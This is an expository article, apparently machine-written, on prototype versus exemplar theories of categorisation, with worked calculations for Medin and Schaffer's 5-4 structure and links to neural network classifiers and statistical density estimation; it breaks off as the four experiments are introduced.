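# Prototype and exemplar models of categories, and what they imply for neural network classifiers

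## Categories, similarity and how a neural network classifies

Prototype models and exemplar models are two families of theory in cognitive psychology about how people sort things into categories. In a prototype model, the mind stores one summary of each category, such as an average dog, and compares a new animal with that summary. In an exemplar model, the mind stores memories of many individual dogs and compares the new animal with those. Psychologists have argued over the two since the late 1970s. The argument now extends to artificial neural networks that sort photographs. These networks also learn their categories from examples, and nobody can tell how they classify just by reading their millions of internal numbers.

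In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch describes categorising something as treating it, for some purpose, as equivalent to other members of a category and different from things outside it. Ignoring differences that don't matter saves effort, and it works because certain attributes tend to occur together. Wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, so someone who knows that a thing is a bird can guess many of its other attributes.

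### Why definitions gave way

The older theory, which goes back to Aristotle, holds that a category is a definition. In *The Classical View*, Smith and Medin (1981) describe the psychological version, in which each concept has a set of features that are singly necessary (every member has them) and jointly sufficient (anything that has them all is a member). A square, for example, is a closed figure with four sides of equal length and equal angles. Definitions also nest, so the definition of a square includes everything that defines a quadrilateral.

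Squares are easy to define, but games, Ludwig Wittgenstein's famous example, are hard. Solitaire has no teams, ring-a-ring-a-roses has no winner, and professional footballers may not find football amusing. Smith and Medin point out that this doesn't prove games have no defining features, since somebody may still find them. Stronger evidence against the idea that categories have definitions came from experiments, which produced findings that definitions gave no reason to expect.

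People consider some members of a category more typical than others, and they largely agree about which. A chair is a good example of furniture and a telephone a very poor one. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked where these differences come from. They took six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with twenty items in each, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. They scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the scores of each item's attributes. These totals closely matched other people's typicality ratings, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

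The same lists gave little support to the idea that categories have definitions. In two of the six categories, the twenty items had no attribute in common. In the other four they had exactly one, and it was usually too broad to define the category, such as "you eat it" for fruit. Yet the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel so sure a definition must exist because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

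Typicality also predicts behaviour other than ratings. In the experiments Rosch reviews, people confirm faster that a typical item belongs to its category, children learn typical members earlier, and adults asked to list a category's members name typical ones first.

Borderline cases are also a problem for definitions. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had thirty students judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as "apple, fruit", in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. Smith and Medin offer two replies in defense of definitions. People may have learned only part of a definition, or a word may have both a technical and an everyday definition, so that a tomato is a fruit by its seeds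 and a vegetable by its place in a meal. These replies can explain why people waver, but they don't explain very well why the wavering is concentrated on items of middling typicality. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) reanalyzed the 1978 data and found that the probability of a "yes" largely followed a threshold curve in typicality, though with systematic deviations. He traced some of these to unfamiliar items and to associations that affected the typicality ratings but were irrelevant to membership.

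Murphy (2002), in the chapter *Theories*, describes Hampton's earlier finding that people agree that Big Ben is a clock and that clocks are furniture, but deny that Big Ben is furniture. This could not happen if people classified things by nested definitions, but it can if they classify by similarity, because the respects in which things are similar may change from one comparison to the next. Big Ben is like other clocks in telling the time, and clocks are like furniture in that people put them in their homes.

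### Similarity as distance

A theory that replaces definitions with similarity needs a way to measure similarity. Researchers usually use a psychological space, in which each stimulus is a point and the distance between two points represents how different the stimuli seem. They reconstruct this space from people's judgments using multidimensional scaling. People rate the similarity of every pair of items in a set, and an algorithm places the items as points and moves them until similar pairs are close together and dissimilar pairs are far apart. The researcher allows enough dimensions to make the remaining mismatch between distances and ratings acceptably small. The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that distances in a space can capture similarity at all.

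Rosch and Mervis applied the method to five of their categories and found that the most typical items lay near the centre of the space. The more attributes an item shared with the others, the nearer it was to the centre (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.95).

Distance is not yet similarity. The rule that turns one into the other is the similarity gradient, and Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that it has the same form everywhere:

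$$s = e^{-cd}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two stimuli, $s$ is their similarity, and $c$ sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. Equal steps in distance reduce similarity by equal proportions. If one step halves it, two steps leave a quarter and three leave an eighth, so distant stimuli count for almost nothing compared with near ones.

Shepard had a reason for this shape, which Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, restate. Suppose an animal eats one unfamiliar berry and falls ill. Berries of that kind occupy some region of the animal's psychological space, and the region includes the berry it ate, but the animal does not know how large the region is or where its edges lie. How likely is it that a second berry, at distance $x$, falls in the same region? In one dimension the sum is short. An interval of length $s$ can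 cover the first berry in a range of positions proportional to $s$, and can cover both berries in a range proportional to $s - x$, provided $s$ is greater than $x$. If the animal knows only the average length $\mu$ of such intervals, the least committal assumption (the one of maximum entropy) is that lengths follow $e^{-s/\mu}$. Adding up over all lengths gives

$$\frac{\int_x^\infty (s-x)\,e^{-s/\mu}\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s\,e^{-s/\mu}\,ds} = e^{-x/\mu}$$

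which is exactly the exponential. Other reasonable assumptions about size give something close to it.

Shepard's evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli such as colours, speech sounds and Morse code signals. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 of each. They used 214,200 existing similarity ratings and collected 390,819 judgements of how likely a second animal was to have a certain enzyme if the first one had it. For the similarity ratings, an exponential curve explained 85% of the variance for animals, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables, while a straight line explained 78%, 44% and 51%. The enzyme judgements were much noisier, and the exponential explained only about two percentage points more of their variance than the line did.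 The data firmly support the finding that similarity drops fast at first and then levels off. The exponential describes that drop well and economically, but a quadratic curve fit nearly as well throughout, so these data do not single out the exponential.

### When one straight line is enough

Black and white counters scattered on a table are linearly separable by colour if someone can lay a straight stick with all the black counters on one side and all the white ones on the other. With more than two dimensions the stick becomes a flat sheet, but a single weighted sum of the dimensions, compared with a threshold, still tells the categories apart.

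Some simple categories fail this test. Suppose that large dark mushrooms and small pale ones are edible, while large pale ones and small dark ones are poisonous. If size runs along one edge of the table and darkness along the other, the edible kinds sit at two opposite corners and the poisonous kinds at the other two, so no stick laid across the table can separate them. Scoring the mushrooms leads to the same result. If a mushroom gets $a$ points for being large and $b$ points for being dark, the two edible kinds score $a + b$ and $0$, and the two poisonous kinds score $a$ and $b$. Both pairs have the same total, so the edible kinds cannot both score above a threshold that neither poisonous kind passes.

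This matters for theories of categories because, in one common version of the prototype view, people classify items by a weighted sum. As Murphy describes it, an item gains points for each feature it shares with the category's summary, loses points for each mismatch, and counts as a member if the total passes a criterion. Anyone who used that rule with size and darkness as the only features could never learn to sort the mushrooms correctly.

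### From pixels to class scores

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It does so in four steps.

1. The input arrives as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 of them, for the red, green and blue in each pixel.
2. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are features. In image networks the early ones tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, the later ones to textures, parts and whole objects.
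3. The layer just before the end produces a vector, commonly a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. These are the last-layer features, written $h$ below.
4. A final linear step gives every class $k$ a class score (also called a logit), $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. This is a weighted sum of the last-layer features, with one list of weights $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each class. The highest score wins, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

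Gradient descent sets the network's weights by repeatedly changing each one slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error on its training examples. Backpropagation finds those directions by working backward from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

Since the last step is linear, the network can get every training photograph right only if the earlier layers produce last-layer features that flat boundaries can separate by class. For the mushrooms, one extra feature is enough. If size and darkness are each coded as 0 or 1, this feature can be a unit that computes $\max(0, \text{size} + \text{darkness} - 1)$, which is 1 for large dark mushrooms and 0 for the rest. The sum $1 - \text{size} - \text{darkness} + 2 \times \text{unit}$ is then 1 for both edible kinds and 0 for both poisonous ones, so the categories are linearly separable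 in the features, although they were not in the input.

Learned features also change which things count as near each other. Shepard and Kannappan showed this in a very small network whose twenty input units stood for values along a single dimension, such as pitch. Each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) covered a narrow or wide range of neighbouring values. After the network was trained on one value, its response to the others fell off exponentially with distance, as Shepard's theory predicts. Shepard and Kannappan then let backpropagation adjust the hidden units as well, and taught the network ten responses in turn, all to the same five neighbouring values. When they trained an eleventh response on just one of those five, it spread to other values much as before but dropped more sharply at the edges of the group. Training had in effect stretched the space at those edges, although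 far more slowly than it had taught the responses. Modern image networks differ from this one in nearly every respect, but training also shapes the space formed by their last-layer features, and distances in that space need not match the distances people perceive.

### One summary or many memories

Suppose a person sees an Irish terrier. On the prototype view, the person compares it with a single summary of dogs, in which common and distinctive features carry the most weight. On the exemplar view, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, the person's concept of dogs is the set of dogs they remember, with no summary. The terrier counts as a dog because it is very similar to some of those dogs and only slightly similar to the goats and ponies the person remembers. As Murphy explains, both views account for the facts that undermined the idea that categories have definitions.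 A German shepherd is a typical dog because it has the heavily weighted features, or because it resembles many remembered dogs. A tomato is a borderline case because it is about equally similar to two summaries, or to two sets of memories. Because both views explain typicality, researchers have had to compare them using finer predictions and working models such as John Kruschke's ALCOVE, a network with one hidden unit for each training exemplar.

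The word "prototype" has caused confusion because researchers use it in different senses. Rosch meant the clearest cases of a category, as people judge them, and called talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" for most natural categories. Later modellers usually use the word more narrowly, for one point in psychological space that summarises a category, typically the average of its members. Rosch also insisted that facts about typicality limit theories of what the mind stores but don't determine which theory is right, and she counted a store of exemplars among the possibilities. Smith and Medin similarly warn that categorisation data reflect both a representation and a process that uses it, so nobody can infer the representation directly from the data.

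Both warnings apply to machines as much as to people, and they make it worth keeping three questions apart:

- Which model predicts the system's responses?
- What does the system physically store?
- Which training examples does a given output depend on?

Even a simple program can resemble a prototype model in its outputs while storing exemplars, or store only prototypes while its outputs depend on every exemplar. Suppose a program stores the shoulder heights of ten dogs and ten ponies, and labels a new animal by its total similarity to each list. The dogs cluster around 50 centimetres and the ponies around 120, so a prototype model that uses only the two averages will predict nearly every label, even though the program stores exemplars. Now suppose the program calculates the two averages, deletes the lists, and labels each animal by the nearer average. It no longer stores any individual heights,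 but its outputs still depend on all twenty. If one of the dogs is a Great Dane, leaving it out of the calculation lowers the average for dogs, and an animal close to the midpoint may be labelled a pony instead of a dog. A trained image classifier is a harder case of the same kind. Its file contains weights rather than photographs, but those weights depend on every photograph in the training set.

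## The two models stated exactly

The prototype and exemplar models that psychologists now test both use similarities in a psychological space to predict how often people will choose each category. The only difference is that a prototype model compares a new stimulus with one summary point per category, while an exemplar model compares it with every remembered member.

### Distance, similarity and choice

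Write $x_m$ for the value of stimulus $x$ on dimension $m$. The distance between $x$ and another point $y$ is

$$d(x,y) = \sum_m w_m\,|x_m - y_m|$$

where $w_m$ is the attention weight of dimension $m$. A large weight makes differences on that dimension count for more, and a weight of zero removes the dimension altogether. Modellers usually make the weights add up to 1. Because this formula adds up the differences one dimension at a time, it gives city-block distance, the distance a person walks in a town with a square grid of streets. Other versions use ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

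Similarity then follows Shepard's exponential gradient, $s(x,y) = e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$, and modellers call $c$ the sensitivity. If category A has the prototype $p_A$ and category B has $p_B$, the prototype model predicts that people will put $x$ in A with probability

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{s(x,p_A)}{s(x,p_A) + s(x,p_B)}$$

The exemplar model replaces each single similarity with a sum over all the remembered members, written $a$ for those of A and $b$ for those of B:

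$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a} s(x,a)}{\sum_{a} s(x,a) + \sum_{b} s(x,b)}$$

In both models the choice rule is the same: the probability of answering "A" is A's share of the total similarity.

Researchers often add one or two parameters. Griffiths, Canini and colleagues (2007), in *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process*, multiply each category's similarity by a response bias to allow for people who favour one answer. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, raise each category's similarity to a power $\gamma$ before calculating the shares. A large $\gamma$ makes the predicted responses nearly all-or-none, and a $\gamma$ near zero makes them random. This power is redundant in the prototype model, where changing $c$ has the same effect because $(e^{-cd})^\gamma = e^{-\gamma c d}$, but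 not in the exemplar model, where it applies to the whole sum of similarities.

### From the context model to the GCM

The first version of the exemplar equation was the context model, which Medin and Schaffer (1978) introduced in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. The model uses no space or distances. Each dimension $m$ has a number $s_m$ between 0 and 1 for how similar two different values on it are, and the similarity of two stimuli is the product of these numbers over all the dimensions on which they differ. If yellow and blue have a similarity of 0.5, and circles and triangles 0.2, then a yellow circle and a blue triangle have a similarity of 0.1.

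Medin and Schaffer use a mannequin to explain why similarities should be multiplied. It resembles a person in many ways, but nobody would call it one. Under multiplication, one severe mismatch, such as not being alive, can bring the similarity close to zero, however well everything else matches. Multiplication also gives close neighbours disproportionate weight. Suppose every $s_m$ equals $s$. Two remembered members that differ from the stimulus on one dimension and on three dimensions, respectively, contribute $s + s^3$ in total, while two that each differ on two dimensions contribute $2s^2$. The average number of mismatches is two in both cases, but the first pair contributes $s(1-s)^2$ more. At $s = 0.2$, the totals are 0.208 and 0.08.

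A model could store every member of a category and still be insensitive to how values combine in particular members. Medin and Schaffer discuss models that use a stimulus's average distance from the stored members. Since each distance is a sum over dimensions, the average depends only on how common each value is in the category. Medin and Schaffer therefore class average-distance models with prototype models. The exemplar model's distinctive predictions require both stored members and a similarity that drops off steeply with distance.

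Robert Nosofsky supplied the geometry in the 1980s with his generalized context model (GCM), which is the exemplar model in the form given above. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, explain the connection. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

$$e^{-c\sum_m w_m|x_m-a_m|} = \prod_m e^{-c\,w_m|x_m-a_m|}$$

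If every dimension has two values, one unit apart, the GCM's similarity formula becomes Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule with $s_m = e^{-c\,w_m}$. A low $s_m$ then means that people attend to dimension $m$. The GCM also covers dimensions with many values, which the original rule did not.

The equation leaves much open about what happens in the mind. Medin and Schaffer allow the stored memories to be incomplete. Someone who suspects that all the red cards belong to A may remember little about their shapes, and the model represents this with an $s_m$ near 1 for shape. The person also doesn't have to compare the stimulus with every memory. If the stimulus brings to mind just one remembered member, with a probability proportional to similarity, and the person answers with that member's category, the response probabilities are exactly the same.

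### The 5-4 structure by hand

To tell the models apart, Medin and Schaffer designed a set of categories now known as the 5-4 structure. Their stimuli were cards showing geometric forms that varied in colour, form, size and number, with two values on each dimension. Four digits, each 1 or 2, describe a card. If 1 stands for red, triangle, large and single, then 1112 is a pair of large red triangles and 1212 is a pair of large red circles. The training cards are:

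- Category A: 1112, 1212, 1211, 1121, 2111
- Category B: 1122, 2112, 2221, 2222

The most common values in A give the prototype 1111, which is not one of the training cards. The prototype of B is 2222, which is. (B is evenly split on the second dimension, and modellers give its prototype a 2 there as the opposite of A's 1.)

Now let every mismatch multiply similarity by 0.2. In the GCM this corresponds to four equal weights of 0.25 and a $c$ of about 6.4. One, two, three and four mismatches leave similarities of 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and 0.0016. The exemplar model needs nine comparisons for each card:

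| Remembered member | Similarity to 1112 | Similarity to 1212 |
|---|---|---|
| 1112 (A) | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1212 (A) | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1211 (A) | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1121 (A) | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 2111 (A) | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| **Sum for A** | **1.32** | **1.416** |
| 1122 (B) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2112 (B) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2221 (B) | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| 2222 (B) | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| **Sum for B** | **0.4096** | **0.128** |

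The probability of answering "A" is 1.32 / 1.7296, or about 0.76, for 1112, and 1.416 / 1.544, or about 0.92, for 1212. The probability is lower for 1112 because that card is one step away from one other member of A and two members of B, while 1212 is one step away from two other members of A and none of B. For the unseen card 1111, the sums are 0.84 for A and 0.0896 for B, so the probability is about 0.90.

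The prototype model compares each card with only two prototypes, 1111 and 2222. Card 1112 has one mismatch with 1111 and three with 2222, so the probability of A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 0.96. Card 1212 has two mismatches with each prototype, so the probability is 0.50. Card 1111 matches A's prototype exactly, so the probability is nearly 1.

The same arithmetic gives the predictions for all nine training cards and for 1111. The last column shows the predictions of a prototype model that ignores the second dimension and still uses 0.2 for each mismatch on the other three.

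| Card | Exemplar model | Prototype model, equal weights | Prototype model, second dimension ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1112 (A) | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 1212 (A) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1211 (A) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1121 (A) | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 2111 (A) | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 1122 (B) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2112 (B) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2221 (B) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 2222 (B) | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
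| 1111 (unseen) | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

### What changing the weights can and cannot do

The last column shows that attention weights matter a lot to the prototype model, so it is fair to ask whether some other choice of weights would put 1212 ahead of 1112. None does. To see why, take the logarithm of the odds of answering "A":

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} = c\,\big[d(x,p_B) - d(x,p_A)\big]$$

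Each dimension adds $c\,w_m$ to this total if the card has the value of A's prototype, and subtracts $c\,w_m$ if it has the value of B's. For the two cards this gives

$$1112:\; c\,(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 - w_4) \qquad\quad 1212:\; c\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3 - w_4)$$

The total for 1112 is higher by $2c\,w_2$, and no weight is negative, so 1212 can at best tie, when $w_2 = 0$. Using category averages as the prototypes shrinks the gap to $0.2\,c\,w_2$ but doesn't reverse it, because the averages on the second dimension are 1.4 for A and 1.5 for B.

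Medin and Schaffer note that the exemplar model predicts 1212 will be easier than 1112 over a large range of parameter values, but not all of them. With equal weights, the prediction holds until the similarity per mismatch reaches about 0.83. Above that, all the cards look nearly alike, and the model predicts that 1112 will be slightly easier. So if people find 1212 easier, that counts against every prototype model of this form, whereas the opposite result would only narrow down the exemplar model's parameters.

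The exemplar model's ranking of the unseen prototype card, 1111, also depends on the similarity value given to each mismatch. At 0.2 per mismatch, 1111 falls slightly below the old card 1212. At 0.4 the order reverses, with 0.81 for 1111 and 0.78 for 1212. Medin and Schaffer model forgetting as a rise in this value as memories become less distinct. Forgetting affects an old card more than an unseen card with many close neighbours in its category, because the old card depends heavily on its match with its own memory. The exemplar model can therefore predict that people perform very well on a prototype they never saw, and that this performance declines more slowly than performance on old cards, without assuming that they stored a prototype.

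The 5-4 structure is linearly separable, although some summaries of this debate say it is not. On the first, third and fourth dimensions taken together, every member of A has at most one 2 and every member of B has at least two. Equal weights make the categories look less separable than they are, because they leave three of the nine training cards (1212, 1122 and 2112) at exactly 0.50. Medin and Schaffer's first experiment did use inseparable categories. In the present notation, A contained 1111, 1212 and 2121, and B contained 2222, 1211 and 2122. The pair 1212 and 2121 has each value of each dimension once, and so does the pair 1211 and 2122, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total and cannot separate A from B. Medin and Schaffer built the 5-4 structure to meet the possible objection that people form prototypes only when categories are separable.

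The prototype model can fail completely when categories are inseparable. In the mushroom example, the large dark and small pale kinds are edible and the other two are poisonous. The average edible mushroom is medium-sized and medium-dark, and so is the average poisonous one. Because the two prototypes are identical, the model gives every mushroom a 0.50 probability of being edible, whatever the weights. An exemplar model that multiplies similarity by 0.2 for each mismatch gives a large dark mushroom a 0.72 probability of being edible, because it matches one edible kind exactly and has a similarity of only 0.2 to each poisonous kind.

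### The same models as statistics

Both models also correspond to standard methods in statistics. Suppose someone knew how likely each category was to produce a given stimulus, $p(x \mid A)$ and $p(x \mid B)$, and how common each category was overall, $P(A)$ and $P(B)$. Bayes' rule would then give

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid A)\,P(A)}{p(x\mid A)\,P(A) + p(x\mid B)\,P(B)}$$

The choice rule has the same form, with the similarity of $x$ to category $A$ in place of $p(x \mid A)$ and the response bias in place of $P(A)$. Ashby and Alfonso-Reese worked out this correspondence in *Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995). In their analysis, prototype and exemplar models are two ways of estimating a probability distribution from examples.

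A prototype model is a parametric estimate: it assumes that each category's distribution has a certain shape and estimates only a few numbers, such as where the centre lies. If similarity falls with *squared* straight-line distance, as $e^{-c\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}$, the shape is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the category average $\mu$, with variance $1/(2c)$ in every direction. This is the sense in which Battleday and colleagues call a prototype model a Gaussian classifier. For categories of equal frequency, the log odds become

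$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} = 2c\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)\cdot x + c\,\big(\lVert\mu_B\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_A\rVert^2\big)$$

The squared terms in $x$ cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the dimensions plus a constant. The boundary between the categories is therefore flat, and the formula has the same form as the difference between two class scores in a deep classifier. With the plain exponential and city-block distance, the assumed shape has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a Gaussian. The choice between the two shapes doesn't affect the 5-4 calculation, because every difference there is 0 or 1 and squaring changes neither.

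A prototype alone doesn't record how much a category varies. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, give the example of a sphere halfway in size between a typical basketball and a typical watermelon. It is probably a watermelon, because watermelons vary much more in size, but a model that stores only the two averages can't tell, since the sphere is equally close to both. Battleday and colleagues include versions of the prototype model that add an estimate of spread. The boundary between categories stays flat if they all have the same spread, but it can curve if each has its own. With separate spreads, the model can classify the sphere as a watermelon while still storing only a short summary of each category.

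An exemplar model is a nonparametric estimate, meaning that it doesn't assume a shape for the whole category. It puts a small hill of probability on each remembered member and adds up the hills, which statisticians call kernel density estimation. The sum also accounts for how common each category is. If $N_A$ of the $N$ remembered members belong to category A, the density estimate for A is the average of its hills, and its base rate is $N_A/N$. When the two are multiplied, $N_A$ cancels, leaving the sum of the hills divided by $N$, and $N$ is the same for every category. In the 5-4 structure, if all the cards looked identical, the exemplar model would predict "A" with probability 5/9, and the prototype model would predict it with probability 1/2.

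The exemplar model is closely related to the nearest-neighbour classifier in machine learning, which labels an item by a vote among the $k$ stored examples closest to it. Battleday and colleagues describe the exemplar model as a version in which $k$ is the total number of examples and nearer ones have a larger vote. As $c$ grows, the nearest example comes to dominate the vote. In that limit, the model classifies every training item correctly, however intermixed the two categories are, unless the same stimulus appears in both.

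Griffiths and colleagues point out that, because of this flexibility, nonparametric methods need more data to estimate a distribution well. With few examples, a simple summary may do better even if its assumed shape is somewhat wrong. Love, Medin and Gureckis (2002), in *SUSTAIN*, describe the same trade-off for learners in general. A learner that is too simple can't find the right boundary, while one that is too powerful may learn its training examples with a boundary that depends on chance features of the sample.

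### Several points per category

A single prototype describes spoons poorly. Love and colleagues explain that spoons tend to be either large and wooden or small and steel, so their average matches neither kind. Storing every spoon would solve this, but so would storing one summary for each kind.

The varying abstraction model, which Vanpaemel, Storms and Ons proposed in 2005, makes this idea general. It divides the members of a category into $K$ clusters, averages each cluster into a prototype of its own, written $p_{A,k}$, and adds up the similarities:

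$$S_A(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s(x,\,p_{A,k})$$

As Griffiths and colleagues explain, $K = 1$ gives the prototype model, and $K$ equal to the number of members gives the exemplar model. Many other models lie between these two. Five members can form clusters in 52 ways and four members in 15, so the 5-4 structure alone allows 780 versions of the model. Yves Rosseel's mixture model of categorization (2002) expresses the same idea with probabilities. Each cluster has its own distribution, and the category's distribution is a weighted sum of them. A cluster may belong to one category or be shared by several.

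Neither model settles how many clusters a learner should form. John Anderson's rational model of categorization (1990) gives a rule for this, which Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2006), in *A More Rational Model of Categorization*, set out. The rule depends on a coupling probability $q$, the chance that any two items belong to the same cluster. After $i$ items, the next one has these prior probabilities:

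$$P(\text{join a cluster of } n \text{ items}) = \frac{q\,n}{(1-q) + q\,i} \qquad P(\text{start a new cluster}) = \frac{1-q}{(1-q) + q\,i}$$

With $q = 0.5$ and four items in clusters of three and one, the next item has a 0.6 chance of joining the larger cluster, 0.2 of joining the smaller, and 0.2 of starting its own. The model then multiplies each of these probabilities by how well the item's features fit that cluster. For example, if all three items in the larger cluster are red, the probability that another item in that cluster is red is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.8. The model treats the category label as one more feature, so it classifies an item by predicting the missing label from the clusters.

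An exact calculation must consider every way of clustering the items, and ten items can be clustered in 115,975 ways. Anderson's shortcut was to put each item in its most probable cluster as it arrived and never move it. Sanborn and colleagues tested this shortcut on the six training items of Medin and Schaffer's first experiment, for which the exact answer can be computed. Two other approximations came close to the exact answer, but the shortcut's predictions shifted considerably with $q$. They also note that the rule for forming clusters is mathematically the same as the Dirichlet process mixture model, a standard statistical tool that Anderson had arrived at independently.

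Nosofsky proved in *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* that Anderson's rational model reduces to Medin and Schaffer's context model when each cluster corresponds to a single exemplar. Griffiths and colleagues built a more general model using a hierarchical Dirichlet process, in which one parameter governs how many clusters each category tends to have and another governs how readily categories share clusters. Extreme settings give the exemplar model, the prototype model or Anderson's model. At settings in between, the examples determine the number of clusters separately for each category.

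SUSTAIN, the model of Love and colleagues, begins with one cluster and adds another when it makes a mistake. Suppose it has a cluster of small birds and a cluster of four-legged mammals, and is then shown a bat. The bat is closer to the birds, so SUSTAIN predicts "bird". After feedback that the bat is a mammal, it creates a new cluster centred on that bat. This cluster starts as an exemplar but can become a prototype of bats as others join it. Unlike the summed-similarity models, SUSTAIN makes its clusters compete, and the winner determines the response. The same examples can also produce different clusters if they are presented in a different order.

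Zubek and Kuncheva observe that, technically, prototype and exemplar theories differ only in how many points represent a category. In the machine-learning methods they review, it also matters which points a system keeps. Peter Hart's condensed nearest-neighbour method, from 1968, starts with one stored example and goes through the rest, adding each one that those already stored misclassify, until no errors remain. It tends to keep examples near the boundary between classes, including exceptions. Dennis Wilson's editing method, from 1972, deletes every example that its nearest neighbours would misclassify, which tends to leave the examples deep inside each class. Zubek and Kuncheva liken Hart's method to the exemplar view and Wilson's to the prototype view, although both methods keep real examples rather than calculating averages.

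## What experiments on people show

The first laboratory evidence that people store prototypes came from patterns of dots. For *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968), Michael Posner and Steven Keele made each prototype by placing nine dots on a grid, then shifted each dot a little to make distorted copies. People learned to sort the copies of several prototypes into categories without seeing the prototypes, and they classified the prototypes well in a later test.

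Medin and Schaffer, who reviewed the next decade of such studies, report that people usually classify an unseen prototype about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on, and better than other new patterns. Over days or weeks, people's accuracy drops less on the prototype than on the trained patterns, and they often end up classifying the prototype at least as accurately as the trained patterns. The obvious explanation is that people form an average during training and remember it longer than they remember particular patterns.

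### A prototype effect without a stored prototype

The context model can predict both results without a stored prototype. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, demonstrated the same thing by simulation with MINERVA 2, a computer model that stores a separate trace of every experience and nothing else. A trace is a list of features, each +1, −1 or 0 (unknown). Some of the features encode the pattern and the rest encode the category's name. To classify a pattern, the model compares it with every trace at once and adds up what comes back:

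$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j P_j\,T_{ij} \qquad A_i = S_i^3 \qquad C_j = \sum_i A_i\,T_{ij}$$

Here $P_j$ is feature $j$ of the test pattern (the probe), $T_{ij}$ is the same feature in trace $i$, and $N$ is the number of features known in the probe or the trace. $S_i$ is the similarity of the trace to the probe, and its cube $A_i$ is the trace's activation. Cubing has much the same effect as the exponential gradient. For example, traces with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 get activations of 0.512 and 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1. The sums $C_j$ make up the "echo", a blend of all the traces weighted by activation. Since the traces include category names, the echo contains a blurred name, and the model picks the category whose name correlates best with it.

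The model can also retrieve a pattern from a category name. Hintzman stored 3, 6 or 9 distorted copies of a prototype, each with 4 of its 13 pattern features reversed, and then probed the model with only the category's name. The model had never received the prototype, but its output, called the echo, resembled it, with average correlations of 0.62 for 3 copies, 0.73 for 6 and 0.79 for 9. In one example with nine copies, the echo differed in sign from the prototype on only one feature, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored copy was.

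Hintzman then simulated 300 participants in a typical dot-pattern experiment, modelling forgetting as a 75% chance of losing each stored feature. The simulated participants classified unseen prototypes better than other new patterns, and forgetting hurt their performance less on the prototypes than on the trained patterns. As in the context model, this happens because classifying a trained pattern depends heavily on that pattern's own trace, which starts out about 18 times as active as a trace that differs from the pattern in four features. Classifying an unseen prototype depends instead on its moderate similarity to every member of its category.

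MINERVA 2 forgot faster than people do, although storing six copies of each pattern brought it closer to human performance. It also did better after training on mild distortions than on strong ones, while summaries of the human research often reported the reverse. Hintzman suspects that the human result is an artefact, because people who trained on strong distortions needed many more trials to reach the required accuracy. A later experiment that equalised the number of trials agreed with the model. Hintzman did not try to fit human scores exactly, so his simulations leave open whether people work like MINERVA 2, but they do show that good performance on an unseen prototype is not evidence that anyone stored it.

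Some of the prototype effect may not depend on training. In two experiments in *False Prototype Enhancement Effects*, participants went through a sham subliminal training phase that contained no patterns, then judged which test patterns belonged to the category. They still rated the prototypes as more likely to be members. In two further experiments, the prototype's advantage grew when the prototype and its near copies appeared more often in the test. People can apparently learn the centre of a category from the test itself.

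Researchers still dispute what the dot-pattern experiments show. Homa and colleagues (2019) ran a version in which no training pattern appeared twice, and argued that the results severely challenge exemplar models. Hu and Nosofsky (2022), in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*, responded with an account of that design in which people store only exemplars.

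### Medin and Schaffer's four experiments

Since both theories predict that people will do well on prototypes, Medin and Schaffer looked for cases where the predictions conflict. They ran four experiments, each with 32 volunteers.

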